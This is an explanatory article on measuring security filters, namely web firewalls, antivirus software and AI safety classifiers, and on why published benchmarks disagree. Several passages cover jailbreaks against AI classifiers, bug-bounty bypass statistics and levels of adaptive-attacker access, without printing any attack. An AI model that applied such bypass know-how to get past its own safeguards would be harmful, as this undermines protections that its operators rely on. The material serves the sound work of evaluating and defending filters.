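# Testing Security Filters with Bypass Challenges and Bounties: Web Firewalls, Antivirus and AI Classifiers

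## What does it mean to measure how robust a filter is?

A security filter inspects traffic, files or text and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Websites, personal computers and AI models all depend on filters, and the companies that sell or run them publish figures for how well they work. To produce these figures, some testers run a prepared list of attacks against a filter and count how many it stops, while others pay outsiders to try to get past it.

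A web application firewall (WAF) inspects web requests before they reach a website's software. *Web Application Firewall*, a reference page from the web security foundation OWASP, describes it as applying a set of rules to web traffic, mostly against common attacks. For example, a WAF protecting an online shop should allow a search for "blue kettle" but block one containing a piece of a database command, typed in the hope that the shop's software will run it and reveal the customer list.

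Fixing the shop software would stop it from running the command. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* explains why owners often can't do this quickly: their developers are busy, another company wrote the program and they have no right to change it, or the change would need a new contract. A WAF rule can help protect the shop in the meantime, but the flaw remains, and a request that gets past the rule can still exploit it.

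Antivirus software does a similar job for files. USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020), which reproduces definitions from the US cybersecurity agency, defines it as a program that monitors a computer or network for malware (malicious software) and prevents or contains it. If someone receives an emailed invoice, for example, the antivirus program scans the attachment when it arrives or when the person opens it. The glossary entry *on access scanning* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes this as scanning each file when it is downloaded, opened or executed. The weakness that the filter protects is partly human, because a computer will run most programs that its owner opens, and a convincing invoice can fool the owner.

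An AI classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks the inputs or outputs of an AI model and blocks prohibited content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a classifier that should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. Claude is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, but this training often fails against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. When Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a Claude model without classifiers, the model refused only 14% of them. With classifiers, the figure rose above 95%.

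A filter can block a request without returning an error message. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, the system sends the request to a less capable model instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

In all three cases the filter is one of several layers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the stack may have none that go all the way through. This requires the holes to be in different places. NIST (2025), in a survey of attacks on AI systems, warns that classifiers may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Measuring a filter alone therefore gives testers limited information about the whole stack.

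### Block rate and false positive rate

Two fractions describe a filter's performance on a given test:

block rate = harmful items blocked ÷ all harmful items in the test

false positive rate = harmless items blocked ÷ all harmless items in the test

The block rate is also called the true positive rate or detection rate. Each fraction has its own denominator, so neither depends on how common attacks are. Some testers combine the two into one score, called balanced accuracy.

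Both fractions depend on the items being sorted correctly. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a standards body for antivirus testing, asks testers to check whether each sample is malicious, innocent or invalid, and its *Suggested Methods* (2018) adds that a malicious sample should ideally be seen to work. A broken sample left in the test wrongly raises the score of a filter that blocks it and lowers the score of one that ignores it. WAF tests have the same problem. *Evaluating the Security Efficacy of Web Application Firewalls (WAFs)*, an article by Imperva, which sells WAFs, points out that a WAF may block an attack that could not have worked because the website behind it never decodes the encoding the attack uses.

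The two rates usually move together. Many filters score each item and block everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless items. Changing the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other, while a better classifier can improve both. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". For biology, the margin was so wide at launch that the classifiers blocked almost all queries to Fable 5. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing.

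How much a false positive rate matters depends on how rare attacks are, which neither formula includes. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its filter has a block rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

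Of the 10,940 requests that the filter blocks, 950 are attacks, which is under 9%. The rest are from ordinary visitors, even though catching 95% of attacks and wrongly blocking 1% of legitimate requests sounds like a good result.

Raising the block rate hardly helps. A filter that caught all 1,000 attacks would still block 9,990 harmless requests, so attacks would make up about 9.1% of what it blocked. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to about 49%.

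Ignoring the rarity of attacks is what statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is its classic treatment in computer security. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which contain traces of two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, about 58% of its alarms would still be real. If it caught every intrusion but raised one false alarm per thousand events, only about 2% would be real.

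Axelsson worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. When a filter blocks automatically, false alarms instead affect users, such as the customer whose payment fails or the student whose chemistry question goes unanswered. The operator may respond by loosening the filter or switching it off.

This is why developers of AI classifiers work hard to reduce even small percentages. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised the share of real conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At a million requests a day, the first rate would mean 3,800 extra refusals and the second 500 flags. These are not strictly false positive rates, because nobody has sorted the live traffic into harmful and harmless, but the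 share flagged is a close approximation when nearly all requests are harmless.

Small rates are also hard to measure precisely. The 0.38-point rise, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, amounts to about 19 of them, and Anthropic noted that it was not statistically significant.

### Why the block rate is not robustness

A single missed attack can be enough for a shop to lose its customer list, so the website's 50 missed attacks matter even though they were only about one in 20,000 of the 989,060 requests that got through.

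A block rate is an average. Write b(a) = 1 if the filter blocks attack a, and b(a) = 0 if it doesn't. For a test with n attacks,

block rate = [b(a₁) + b(a₂) + … + b(aₙ)] ÷ n

Robustness concerns the smallest value of b(a) over every attack an attacker could devise, including ones nobody has listed. If the filter misses a single attack, that minimum is zero, no matter how many others it stops. NIST makes the same distinction, associating accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance.

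A filter with a 95% block rate can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, the attacker would have a 64% chance of at least one success after 20 attempts, and more than 99% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent. Sending an identical request again will often get an identical refusal, which makes the attacker's chances lower than this calculation suggests. But an attacker who learns something from each refusal can choose the next attempt better, which makes them higher.

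An attacker looks for a bypass, which is a harmful input that passes the filter and still does what the attacker wants. The second condition matters because changes that disguise an attack can also spoil it. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, it answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two different jailbreaks. An attacker who used either jailbreak to get past a filter would get noticeably worse help from the model.

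People often use "bypass" and "jailbreak" interchangeably when discussing AI classifiers, as Anthropic does. Some bounties count an attack as a full success only if it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on many or all of a set of prohibited questions.

If one bypass is enough to fail a filter, then probably every filter fails. Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust. Testers can keep this strict standard or relax it, and the two choices lead to different tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) keep it in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They ask whether a defence holds at all against an attacker with plenty of computing power, without considering how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors has not earned the trust people place in good encryption.

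The other approach measures robustness by how hard it is to attack the filter successfully. NIST acknowledges that testing can close off enough routes to put a successful attack beyond the effort or ability of many would-be attackers, even if some route always remains. This approach seems more useful for filters, since hardly anyone expects them to be perfect and they are rarely the only defense. But difficulty is also harder to measure, because it depends on who is attacking, what they already know and how much they can see of the filter's workings.

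### Three families of test

The simplest way to test a filter is to replay known attacks. The tester collects attacks that criminals have used or researchers have published, sends them to the filter, and reports the percentage it blocks. This is a fixed test because the tester chooses the attacks beforehand and does not change them in response to the filter. Fixed tests suit comparisons between products because they are easy to repeat and each filter can be tested on the same attacks.

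Collections of known attacks become outdated. Nasr and colleagues complain that many studies of AI defences reuse jailbreak prompts that worked against some earlier model. A filter can do well on these prompts because its developers have already dealt with them. Antivirus testers have another reason to use existing attacks. AMTSO's *Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018) forbids creating new malware for testing because a test must not endanger the public.

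A tester can also alter known attacks and replay them to see whether the filter detects other forms of an attack or only the original. OWASP cautions that stopping one version of an attack doesn't establish complete protection, since small changes can evade a rule. The results fit naturally into a coverage table, with attacks down the side, alterations along the top, and "caught" or "missed" in each cell.

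The table shows how the misses are distributed across attacks, which a percentage does not. Suppose a tester tries ten attacks in five forms each and the filter catches 45 of the 50 combinations. The block rate is 90% whether the five misses are scattered across the table or are all five forms of one attack. In the second case, anyone who knows that attack can get past the filter using any of the five forms. Even so, this is still a fixed test if the tester chose the alterations in advance.

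In the third family, an organisation rewards people who search for new attacks. It either offers a bounty, a payment to outsiders who report a flaw, or runs a red-teaming competition, in which people attack a system with permission. The participants are adaptive attackers, who study the filter's responses and change their attacks accordingly. How well they can adapt depends partly on what they can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the system's whole design and can inspect its internal workings, those who see the scores the system assigns to each input, and those who see only the final result.

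Such a search produces a list of bypasses and a record of the time and effort spent finding them. In one round of paid testing on an older classifier system, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about one in every 53,000. Four of the 13 drew out answers to all eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and the finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of those four. A "block rate" of 99.998% calculated from these counts would be useless, because most of the queries were steps in a search that succeeded.

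Hours and query counts reflect the effort a bypass takes better than any percentage does, but they describe only a particular group of people in a particular month. NIST notes that evaluations can miss what attackers with more time, resources or luck would find, and that a result may go out of date when someone invents a new attack. Bypasses also differ in severity. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it.

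A bounty also doesn't measure the false positive rate. A filter that blocked every request would stop every bypass attempt, but it would make the system behind it unusable. A bounty result therefore means little without the false positive rate of the same filter at the same setting.

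## How are web application firewalls benchmarked, and why do the results disagree?

In 2006 the Web Application Security Consortium, an industry group, published the Web Application Firewall Evaluation Criteria (WAFEC), a checklist for buyers. It covered how a WAF fits into a network, which detection techniques it uses, what it logs and how fast it runs. WAFEC included no test attacks or scoring formula, so buyers could use it to learn a product's features but not how many attacks it stopped.

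Later benchmarks took their attacks from free testing tools such as GoTestWAF, which is made by Wallarm, a company that sells a WAF. GoTestWAF puts known attack strings in several encodings and several positions in a web request, then sends the resulting requests to the filter along with harmless ones. It reports the share of attacks blocked, the share of harmless requests allowed, and an overall grade.

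The developers of the Core Rule Set, OWASP's free collection of WAF rules, run narrower tests that check whether the rules work as intended. Researchers from Fastly, another WAF vendor, and from ModSecurity, an open-source program that runs the rules, wrote the Framework for Testing WAFs (FTW), and the Core Rule Set project now uses a successor called go-ftw. Each test contains one request and an expected result, usually the number of the rule that should appear in the filter's log. The test fails if an edited rule stops catching a request it used to catch. Even a perfect go-ftw result therefore doesn't give a block rate for attacks the rules' authors didn't think of.

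WAF vendors wrote most of these tools. They know the subject well, but a vendor's list of attacks will tend to contain the ones its own researchers have studied, which its own product probably blocks. Because the tools are public, rivals can read the list and adjust their products to pass.

### Check Point's comparison

The largest public comparison also comes from a vendor, Check Point, which sells CloudGuard WAF and publishes an open-source version called open-appsec. Check Point's *WAF Security Test Results 2026* presents it as the company's third annual evaluation, and open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2026* gives the details.

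Check Point's testers collected the harmless traffic by browsing 692 real websites, 404 of them shops. They signed up for accounts, filled shopping carts, searched and uploaded files, and recorded the 1,040,242 requests their browsers sent. The 74,284 malicious payloads came from a public collection that mgm security partners, a German company, had assembled from many older lists, including GoTestWAF's. The payloads cover well-known types of attack, such as SQL injection (slipping database commands into a request) and cross-site scripting (planting code that runs in another visitor's browser).

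In December 2025, Check Point sent both sets through the filters and recorded which requests each one blocked. It used default settings and also tried a stricter profile where a product offered one. Its own product had no learning period.

| Product and setting | Block rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point CloudGuard / open-appsec, critical | 99.5% | 0.56% | 99.5% |
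| Check Point CloudGuard / open-appsec, default | 99.6% | 0.99% | 99.3% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, default | 91.0% | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| F5 BIG-IP Advanced WAF | 79.0% | 2.9% | 88.1% |
| AWS WAF with added F5 rules | 80.4% | 6.1% | 87.2% |
| AWS WAF | 79.9% | 6.0% | 86.9% |
| ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set | 92.3% | 18.6% | 86.8% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, strict | 97.9% | 25.4% | 86.3% |
| Cloudflare | 63.5% | 0.06% | 81.7% |
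| Fortinet FortiAppSec | 70.1% | 21.4% | 74.4% |
| Microsoft Azure WAF | 97.5% | 54.4% | 71.6% |
| Google Cloud Armor | 91.0% | 57.0% | 67.0% |
| Barracuda | 34.3% | 18.2% | 58.1% |
| Imperva Cloud WAF (2024 result) | 12.0% | 0.009% | 56.0% |

Check Point ranks the products by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the block rate and the share of harmless requests that the filter lets through:

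balanced accuracy = [block rate + (100% − false positive rate)] ÷ 2

Azure: [97.5% + (100% − 54.4%)] ÷ 2 = 71.6%

Cloudflare: [63.5% + (100% − 0.06%)] ÷ 2 = 81.7%

A filter that blocks everything scores 50%, as does one that blocks nothing, so Imperva's 56% is only slightly better than the score for having no filter.

Balanced accuracy gives the block rate and the false positive rate equal weight, however rare attacks are. The website from the previous section receives 1,000 attacks among 1,000,000 requests a day, so one percentage point of block rate represents 10 attacks, while one percentage point of false positive rate represents 9,990 harmless requests. Balanced accuracy therefore counts one missed attack as being as bad as 999 blocked harmless requests. Nobody chose that ratio. It depends on how rare attacks are, and would be 99 to one on a site where one request in 100 is an attack.

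Equal weighting gives a sensible answer for Azure and Cloudflare. At these rates, Azure would miss about 25 of the 1,000 attacks and Cloudflare about 365, but Azure would block about 544,000 harmless requests a day, compared with Cloudflare's 600. A shop couldn't stay open while blocking that many requests, so its owner would have to loosen Azure's rules before using them. The 97.5% block rate therefore comes from a setting that hardly anyone could use.

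Choosing between Cloudflare and F5's NGINX App Protect on its default setting is harder. App Protect leads by 12 points of balanced accuracy and would catch about 275 more attacks a day on this site, but it would also block about 28,000 more harmless requests a day, or roughly 100 for each extra attack caught. It is the better choice only if the owner would accept that tradeoff. That depends on how much harm a blocked request does and whether the site's software has the flaws that the missed attacks exploit, because an attack on a flaw the site doesn't have does no harm.

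Check Point's own product has come first in all three years. That may be because it is very good, but Check Point also chose the attacks, the harmless traffic, the settings and the score. A company that keeps a test set for years can hardly avoid tuning its product to it, even unintentionally. According to open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2024-2025*, the previous round used 73,924 malicious payloads from the same collection, only 360 fewer than in 2025. Over the three rounds, the product's balanced accuracy at its default setting rose from 97.3% to 99.0% and then 99.3%, which Check Point attributes to new versions of its machine-learning engine.

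Check Point has published the requests and the testing program, so anyone with an account on one of these services can repeat the test, which few vendor benchmarks allow. Repeating it would be worthwhile because some scores are unstable. Between the last two rounds, App Protect's default block rate rose from 77.9% to 91.0%, while Cloudflare's fell from 69.3% to 63.5%. The 360 extra payloads make up less than half a percent of the set, too few to explain either change.

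### SecureIQLab's tests

SecureIQLab, a commercial laboratory in Austin, Texas, tests web application and API protection (WAAP) packages. These combine a WAF with defenses for APIs (the interfaces programs use to exchange data) and defenses against bots and floods of traffic.

SecureIQLab's method differs from Check Point's at almost every step. Under its plan for the 2024 round, *Cloud Web Application Firewall (WAF) and Application Programming Interface CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2023), the lab builds web applications with known flaws and places each product in front of them. Before testing a product, the lab runs its attacks against an unprotected target to confirm that they work. Some attacks have been seen in real use, and the lab's researchers write others.

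SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP v3.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report* (2024) gives "security efficacy" scores for 12 products. The lab sent each product more than 3,500 attacks and more than 6,500 harmless requests. Scores ranged from 64.8% for the Swiss product Airlock to 98.8% for Imperva, with an average of 85.5%. All 12 let through at least 99.9% of the harmless requests. The lab attempted to test 15 products, but for Akamai, Fastly and Radware the table has a note to contact SecureIQLab instead of a score. If weak results are more likely to go unpublished, the average is too high.

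An efficacy score averages results across categories that vary greatly in size (the bot category contains three attacks), so it isn't a block rate. One report gives Airlock an efficacy score of 64.8% but a "recall" of 94%, since recall counts missed attacks individually. The lab's figures can also differ between reports. SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Ubika CyberRisk Report* (2024) gives the French product Ubika 84.15%, but the comparative report gives it 80.5%.

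SecureIQLab published its latest round in August 2026. It sent 1,608 attack scenarios and 1,487 legitimate ones to 12 products, according to Softprom's *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP Report* (2026), an announcement from a distributor that sells several of them. Imperva scored 100%, Akamai 90.9%, AWS 76.3% and Cloudflare 60.9%. Harness reported 99.8% for its own product. F5 (2026) reported 92.7%, compared with a group average of 86.8%.

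The lab's scores have varied even more than Check Point's. The average was 85.5% in 2024 and 86.8% in 2026, but it was clearly lower in between. David Ellis, the lab's vice-president of research, said in F5's announcement that the average had risen by roughly 12.3% since the previous round. It seems unlikely that WAFs got so much worse for a year, and the test itself changed. TechTouchAsia's *15 cloud WAAP security providers ranked* (2025) reported that the 2025 test used 1,360 attack techniques. The 2024 test used more than 3,500 attacks, and the 2026 test used 1,608 scenarios. The 2024 score also left out attacks on APIs, while the 2026 round covered APIs and applications built on language models. A vendor that advertises an improvement between rounds is therefore comparing results from different tests.

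### Who pays, and who takes part

The 2023 plan describes the test as non-commissioned and funded by the lab. SecureIQLab (2026) repeated this when it announced the latest round, and added that vendors had no influence on the method, testing or results.

But the lab earns money from the companies it tests. Under the 2023 plan, it offers vendors an optional partnership after testing, which gives them marketing rights to their results. SecureIQLab's *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* also advertises custom comparisons for "brand development" and says that vendors display the lab's badges in their advertising. The cover of Akamai's *2025 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Vendor Report* (2025) says that Akamai commissioned it to compare itself with AWS, Microsoft and Cloudflare. Akamai won, and a promotional page for a SecureIQLab report with the same title, apparently the same document,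 puts Akamai 109% ahead of AWS in security efficacy.

If Akamai scored no more than 100%, a 109% lead means AWS scored below 48%. AWS scored 83.1% in the lab's public round the year before and 76.3% in the one the year after. The low score doesn't prove that Akamai's money affected the result, since the average in the public 2025 round was low too. But marketing rights are worth more to vendors with high scores, so a lab that sells these rights has a reason to prefer tests in which many vendors do well.

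Vendors can also take part in the testing. SecureIQLab follows a testing standard from AMTSO, the antivirus testing body, that gives certain rights to vendors that register as "participants". According to AMTSO's (2025) compliance report on the 2025 round, participants may review how the lab has configured their product, and the lab must contact them during the test if the product seems to be malfunctioning. Testers may charge vendors for involvement in a test, but not extra for participant status.

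Imperva was the only participant in SecureIQLab's 2026 test. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026) lists the other 11 vendors, Check Point among them, as "included", although they may have dealt with the lab in other ways. Imperva was also the only participant in the 2025 test, according to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application Firewall V4.0 Test Q1 2025* (2025).

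Imperva used its right as a participant to comment on the 2025 test, writing that the false positive tests "perhaps deserve to be more discriminating" because most vendors had scored so well.

The criticism seems fair, and it also applies to Imperva's own 2026 result. Thales' *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report*, a page from Imperva's parent company, advertises "Zero False Positives". By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that never occurs in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3 ÷ n. With 1,487 legitimate scenarios, that is 0.2%, or about 2,000 wrongly blocked requests a day on the example website. Check Point's test can measure much smaller rates because it used a million requests, of which Imperva blocked about 94.

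### Imperva's 12% and 99%

Check Point tested Imperva's WAF in October and November 2024, several months after SecureIQLab published its 2024 results. Six product families appear in both tests, although the exact products and settings sometimes differ.

| Product family | Check Point 2024, block rate | Check Point 2024, false positive rate | SecureIQLab 2024, efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% |
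| Google | 83.5% | 50.3% | 80.3% |
| AWS | 79.8% | 5.8% | 83.1% |
| Cloudflare | 69.3% | 0.06% | 81.8% |
| Fortinet | 69.0% | 20.9% | 96.4% |
| Imperva | 12.0% | 0.009% | 98.8% |

Of these six, Imperva and Fortinet have the two highest SecureIQLab scores but the two lowest block rates in Check Point's test. (F5 came second at SecureIQLab with 98.5%, but Check Point tested different F5 products.) The two tests are much closer on AWS and Cloudflare. In the latest rounds, Check Point measured block rates of 79.9% for AWS and 63.5% for Cloudflare, and SecureIQLab gave them efficacy scores of 76.3% and 60.9%. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the scores measure different things.

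Differences in scoring can't explain Imperva's results. An average over categories can differ a lot from the overall share of attacks blocked, but only if a product does much better in some categories than in others. SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2024) on Imperva gives separate block rates for five types of attack that Check Point also used. Imperva blocked 99.3% of attempts to run operating-system commands and 100% of the other four types, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Any weighted average of these five rates would be at least 99.3%, far above 12%.

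The tests also used different attacks within each type. SecureIQLab checked that its attacks worked. Check Point took its payloads from public lists, and its article doesn't describe trying them on a vulnerable application. Some of the payloads may do nothing, but Check Point would still count each one that a filter let through as a miss. Imperva raised this problem in its article on evaluating WAFs. It had also complained about a WAF test by NSS Labs, a US laboratory that has since closed.

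Useless payloads probably explain some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it. Cloudflare wrongly blocked only 0.06% of harmless requests, so it wasn't blocking everything that looked odd, and it still stopped 69.3% of the payloads. Check Point's product stopped 99% with a false positive rate of about 1%, though it had the advantage of being tested by its own vendor.

Check Point also tested a different Imperva package, "Imperva Cloud WAF", while SecureIQLab tested "Cloud WAF and API Security". The larger package might have helped against bots, for example. But SecureIQLab left API attacks out of the 2024 efficacy score, and stopping SQL injection is the basic job of any WAF, even one bought on its own.

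Configuration seems a more promising explanation, because settings can greatly change a WAF's results. In Check Point's 2025 test, switching App Protect from its default to its strict profile raised the false positive rate from 2.9% to 25.4%. Many WAFs can also log an attack without blocking it, and a WAF in that mode would fail a test of blocking even if it detected every attack.

Both testers knew about this problem. SecureIQLab used default rules for most products but switched any "detect only" setting to "block", and where a product needed tuning it followed the vendor's public advice. Check Point checked beforehand that each WAF was in prevention mode. That check, and the fact that Imperva blocked 12% of the payloads, make it unlikely that the whole product was only logging. But a short check can't show that every group of rules was switched on and set to block. A setup with some rules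 blocking and others only logging would fit both results, as well as Imperva's tiny false positive rate in Check Point's test. This is a guess, because neither report shows exactly how the two Imperva setups differed.

Vendor involvement may affect results mostly by changing how products are configured. In its 2023 plan, SecureIQLab invited vendors to review their settings before testing. It was also in contact with Imperva, which supplied a page of marketing text for the lab's 2024 report on Imperva. A vendor that saw its product blocking 12% of attacks would have asked the lab to recheck the result. Check Point's articles don't describe any such opportunity for its competitors.

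With its default settings, Barracuda's WAF blocked nearly all traffic, including harmless requests, because of a limit on the number of headers in a request. Check Point switched that limit off for its test. In 2024, it called Imperva's low block rate surprising but published it without describing a similar investigation.

The 2025 round could have cleared this up, but Check Point reports that shortly after its test began, Imperva's service stopped inspecting the traffic and redirected every request, harmless or malicious, to a web address that didn't exist. The address contained the words "checkpoint" and "waftest". Check Point concluded that someone had set up the redirect by hand to target its testing tool, and called this a counter-productive way to avoid failing the test.

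This serious charge comes from a competitor. Even if true, it doesn't explain the 12% block rate, which Check Point had measured a year earlier. A redirect that applies to all traffic also doesn't show which attacks the filter can recognize. Check Point disqualified Imperva from the 2025 results for this reason, but still printed the old figures alongside the new ones and described Imperva as having the lowest block rate.

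The two tests used different attacks, product packages and scores, and Imperva had a role in SecureIQLab's tests that it didn't have in Check Point's. The documents don't show which difference caused the gap. The most likely main cause seems to be configuration, with the choice of attacks contributing. Someone with an Imperva account could test this by running Check Point's public payloads twice, once with the default settings and once with every rule set to block.

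The false positive rates differ nearly as much, but the cause is easier to see. Check Point found that Azure blocked 54.2% of harmless requests, while SecureIQLab's results imply at most 0.1%. Check Point replayed traffic from hundreds of complicated websites through an untuned filter, whereas SecureIQLab simulated ordinary purchases on its own test sites. SecureIQLab's plan also let testers set up each product by first browsing those sites. A real customer's WAF guards one organization's sites and receives at least some tuning, so its false positive rate is probably between the two.

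### When testers alter known attacks

Both testers also tried variations on familiar attacks. SecureIQLab's 2024 "resiliency" test used 103 variations of three attack types. The table compares them with the lab's standard attacks of the same types.

| Attack type | Imperva, standard | Imperva, altered | Average product, standard | Average product, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 100% | 83% | 99.7% | 89% |
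| Operating-system commands | 99.3% | 95% | 73.3% | 73% |
| SQL injection | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 92% |

The average product missed 0.3% of standard cross-site scripting attacks but about 11% of altered ones. Imperva did worse than average on the altered ones despite its perfect standard score. For operating-system commands, alterations barely changed the average, which was already low. Overall resiliency scores ranged from 54.9% to 99.3%, so products that look alike on standard attacks may differ considerably on altered ones. However, the samples are small, and the report doesn't match each altered attack to an original, so readers can't tell whether the misses were scattered or concentrated on a few attacks.

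By 2026 the resiliency test had grown to 133 cases, and several vendors reported perfect scores. F5 (2026) said in a blog post that it had blocked every case and shared the top score. Thales reported a perfect resiliency score for Imperva, and Prophaze's *A SecureIQLab Validated WAAP Vendor* reported one for its own product. The products have probably improved, but some of the improvement may come from vendors fixing the particular variations they had missed, because the 2023 plan gave participating vendors access to the test logs and a breakdown of their scores. When several products get perfect scores, the test can't show which of them is hardest to get past.

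In its 2025 round, Check Point added attacks altered with padding, which makes a malicious request much larger than usual. Of the ten products it lists, only its own and Google's inspected the whole request. Three others stopped the padded attacks by refusing large requests, including legitimate ones, and the remaining five let the attacks through.

Half the products failed on the padded attacks, but this barely affected the main ranking. If these attacks are the 360 payloads that Check Point added that year, they make up about 0.5% of the malicious set. A filter that missed all of them would lose less than half a percentage point of block rate and about a quarter of a point of balanced accuracy.

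## How has antivirus software been tested, and why have evasion tests been disputed?

Four laboratories, two in Britain and one each in Germany and Austria, publish most of the regular antivirus tests. Their results differ much less than the firewall results do. In a typical round, nearly every well-known product stops more than 95% of the malware, and several stop all of it. But when people have altered malware to get past antivirus programs, they have often succeeded, once in little more than two hours. Testers and vendors have argued for twenty years about whether testing with altered malware is fair, or even ethical.

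### How the laboratories test

AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* describes the German laboratory's two protection tests. In the first, testers open infected websites and emails on identical computers, each running a different product. They use only malware that the lab discovered within the past 24 hours. A product can pass by blocking the web address, the download or the program itself. The testers track every change to the computer, because a product can raise an alarm and still fail to stop the malware. The second test uses widespread malware from the previous four weeks. Each product scans the files, and the testers then run any it missed to see whether the product reacts to the malware's behavior.

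The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives runs a similar live test. If a product asks the user what to do, the testers always choose "Allow", according to the laboratory's *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*. If the computer then becomes infected, they record the case as "user-dependent", which earns the product half credit.

AV-Comparatives examines tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a year but discards many of them. Its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) describes discarding duplicates, addresses that turn out to be harmless, addresses that disappear during the test, and addresses whose attacks don't work on a fully updated computer. About 200 cases remained for those two months.

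This sorting avoids the useless payloads that may have affected Check Point's firewall test. But it limits the test to malware the lab could find, and criminals who write a program for one victim have no reason to put it on a public website. AV-Comparatives cautions that a 100% score means only that a product blocked all the widespread samples in that test.

SE Labs, a British laboratory, also tests products with targeted attacks, in which its testers behave like hackers breaking into a particular computer. Its *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026), which covers April to June, describes 75 public attacks and 25 targeted ones. If the first step of a targeted attack worked, the testers continued to see whether the product would stop them at a later stage. They used free hacking tools that anyone can download. SE Labs stresses that it writes no unique malware, so no vendor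 has a technical reason to do poorly.

The other British laboratory, Virus Bulletin, awards a certificate called VB100. AMTSO (2025) published the certificate's test plan for 2026, which covers only static detection, in which the product examines a file without running it. According to Emsisoft, a vendor that holds the certificate, a product must detect at least 75% of a set of common recent malware and wrongly flag no more than 0.05% of clean files to pass. Detecting 99.5% earns an A+.

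### Scores near 100%

Selinger (2026) reports in *The best security solutions for Windows 11* that AV-TEST tested 14 home products in March and April 2026 with more than 12,000 malware samples. Eight products detected every sample. Kaspersky, Microsoft and Avira each made one mistake, while the other three scored as low as 91.7% on parts of the test. AV-TEST also gives points for speed and for avoiding false alarms. Twelve of the 14 products received at least 17.5 of 18 points, which earned them the label "Top Product". Buyers can use the label to identify the two products that fell short, but not to choose among the twelve.

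The scores for business products are nearly as close together. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) gives results for 16 products on 200 live cases. Two products stopped all 200, 13 scored between 98% and 99.5%, and SenseOn scored 95.5%.

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. Trellix missed four cases and Bitdefender missed none. If the two products were equally good, each case that only one of them missed would be equally likely to be either product's miss, like a coin toss. The chance of all four falling on the same side is:

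2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%

Luck could easily explain that difference, but it is much less likely to explain SenseOn's nine misses, for which the same calculation gives about 0.4%. AV-Comparatives allows for luck by sorting products into clusters and treating those in the same cluster as equally effective, provided their false positive rates are below average.

The vendors of the business products also chose their own settings. CrowdStrike set its protection to "Extra Aggressive", and Elastic set its malware threshold to "aggressive". Elastic's product was the only one to score 100% on both the live cases and a separate set of 1,000 malicious files. It was also one of three with a "high" number of false alarms on non-business software, meaning 31 to 65 by AV-Comparatives' definition. Some business products ship with all protection switched off, so a company that installs one without adjusting it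 could get a very different result.

Four of the products, including SenseOn, use Bitdefender's detection engine along with their own features. Bitdefender itself stopped all 200 attacks, so SenseOn's nine misses probably came from its settings or other parts of the product.

The SE Labs results are more spread out because of the targeted attacks.

| Product | Public attacks stopped (of 75) | Targeted attacks stopped (of 25) | Protection rating | Rating on harmless items | Total rating |
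|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 75 | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| McAfee | 75 | 24 | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Sophos | 75 | 23 | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Norton | 75 | 23 | 97% | 100% | 99% |
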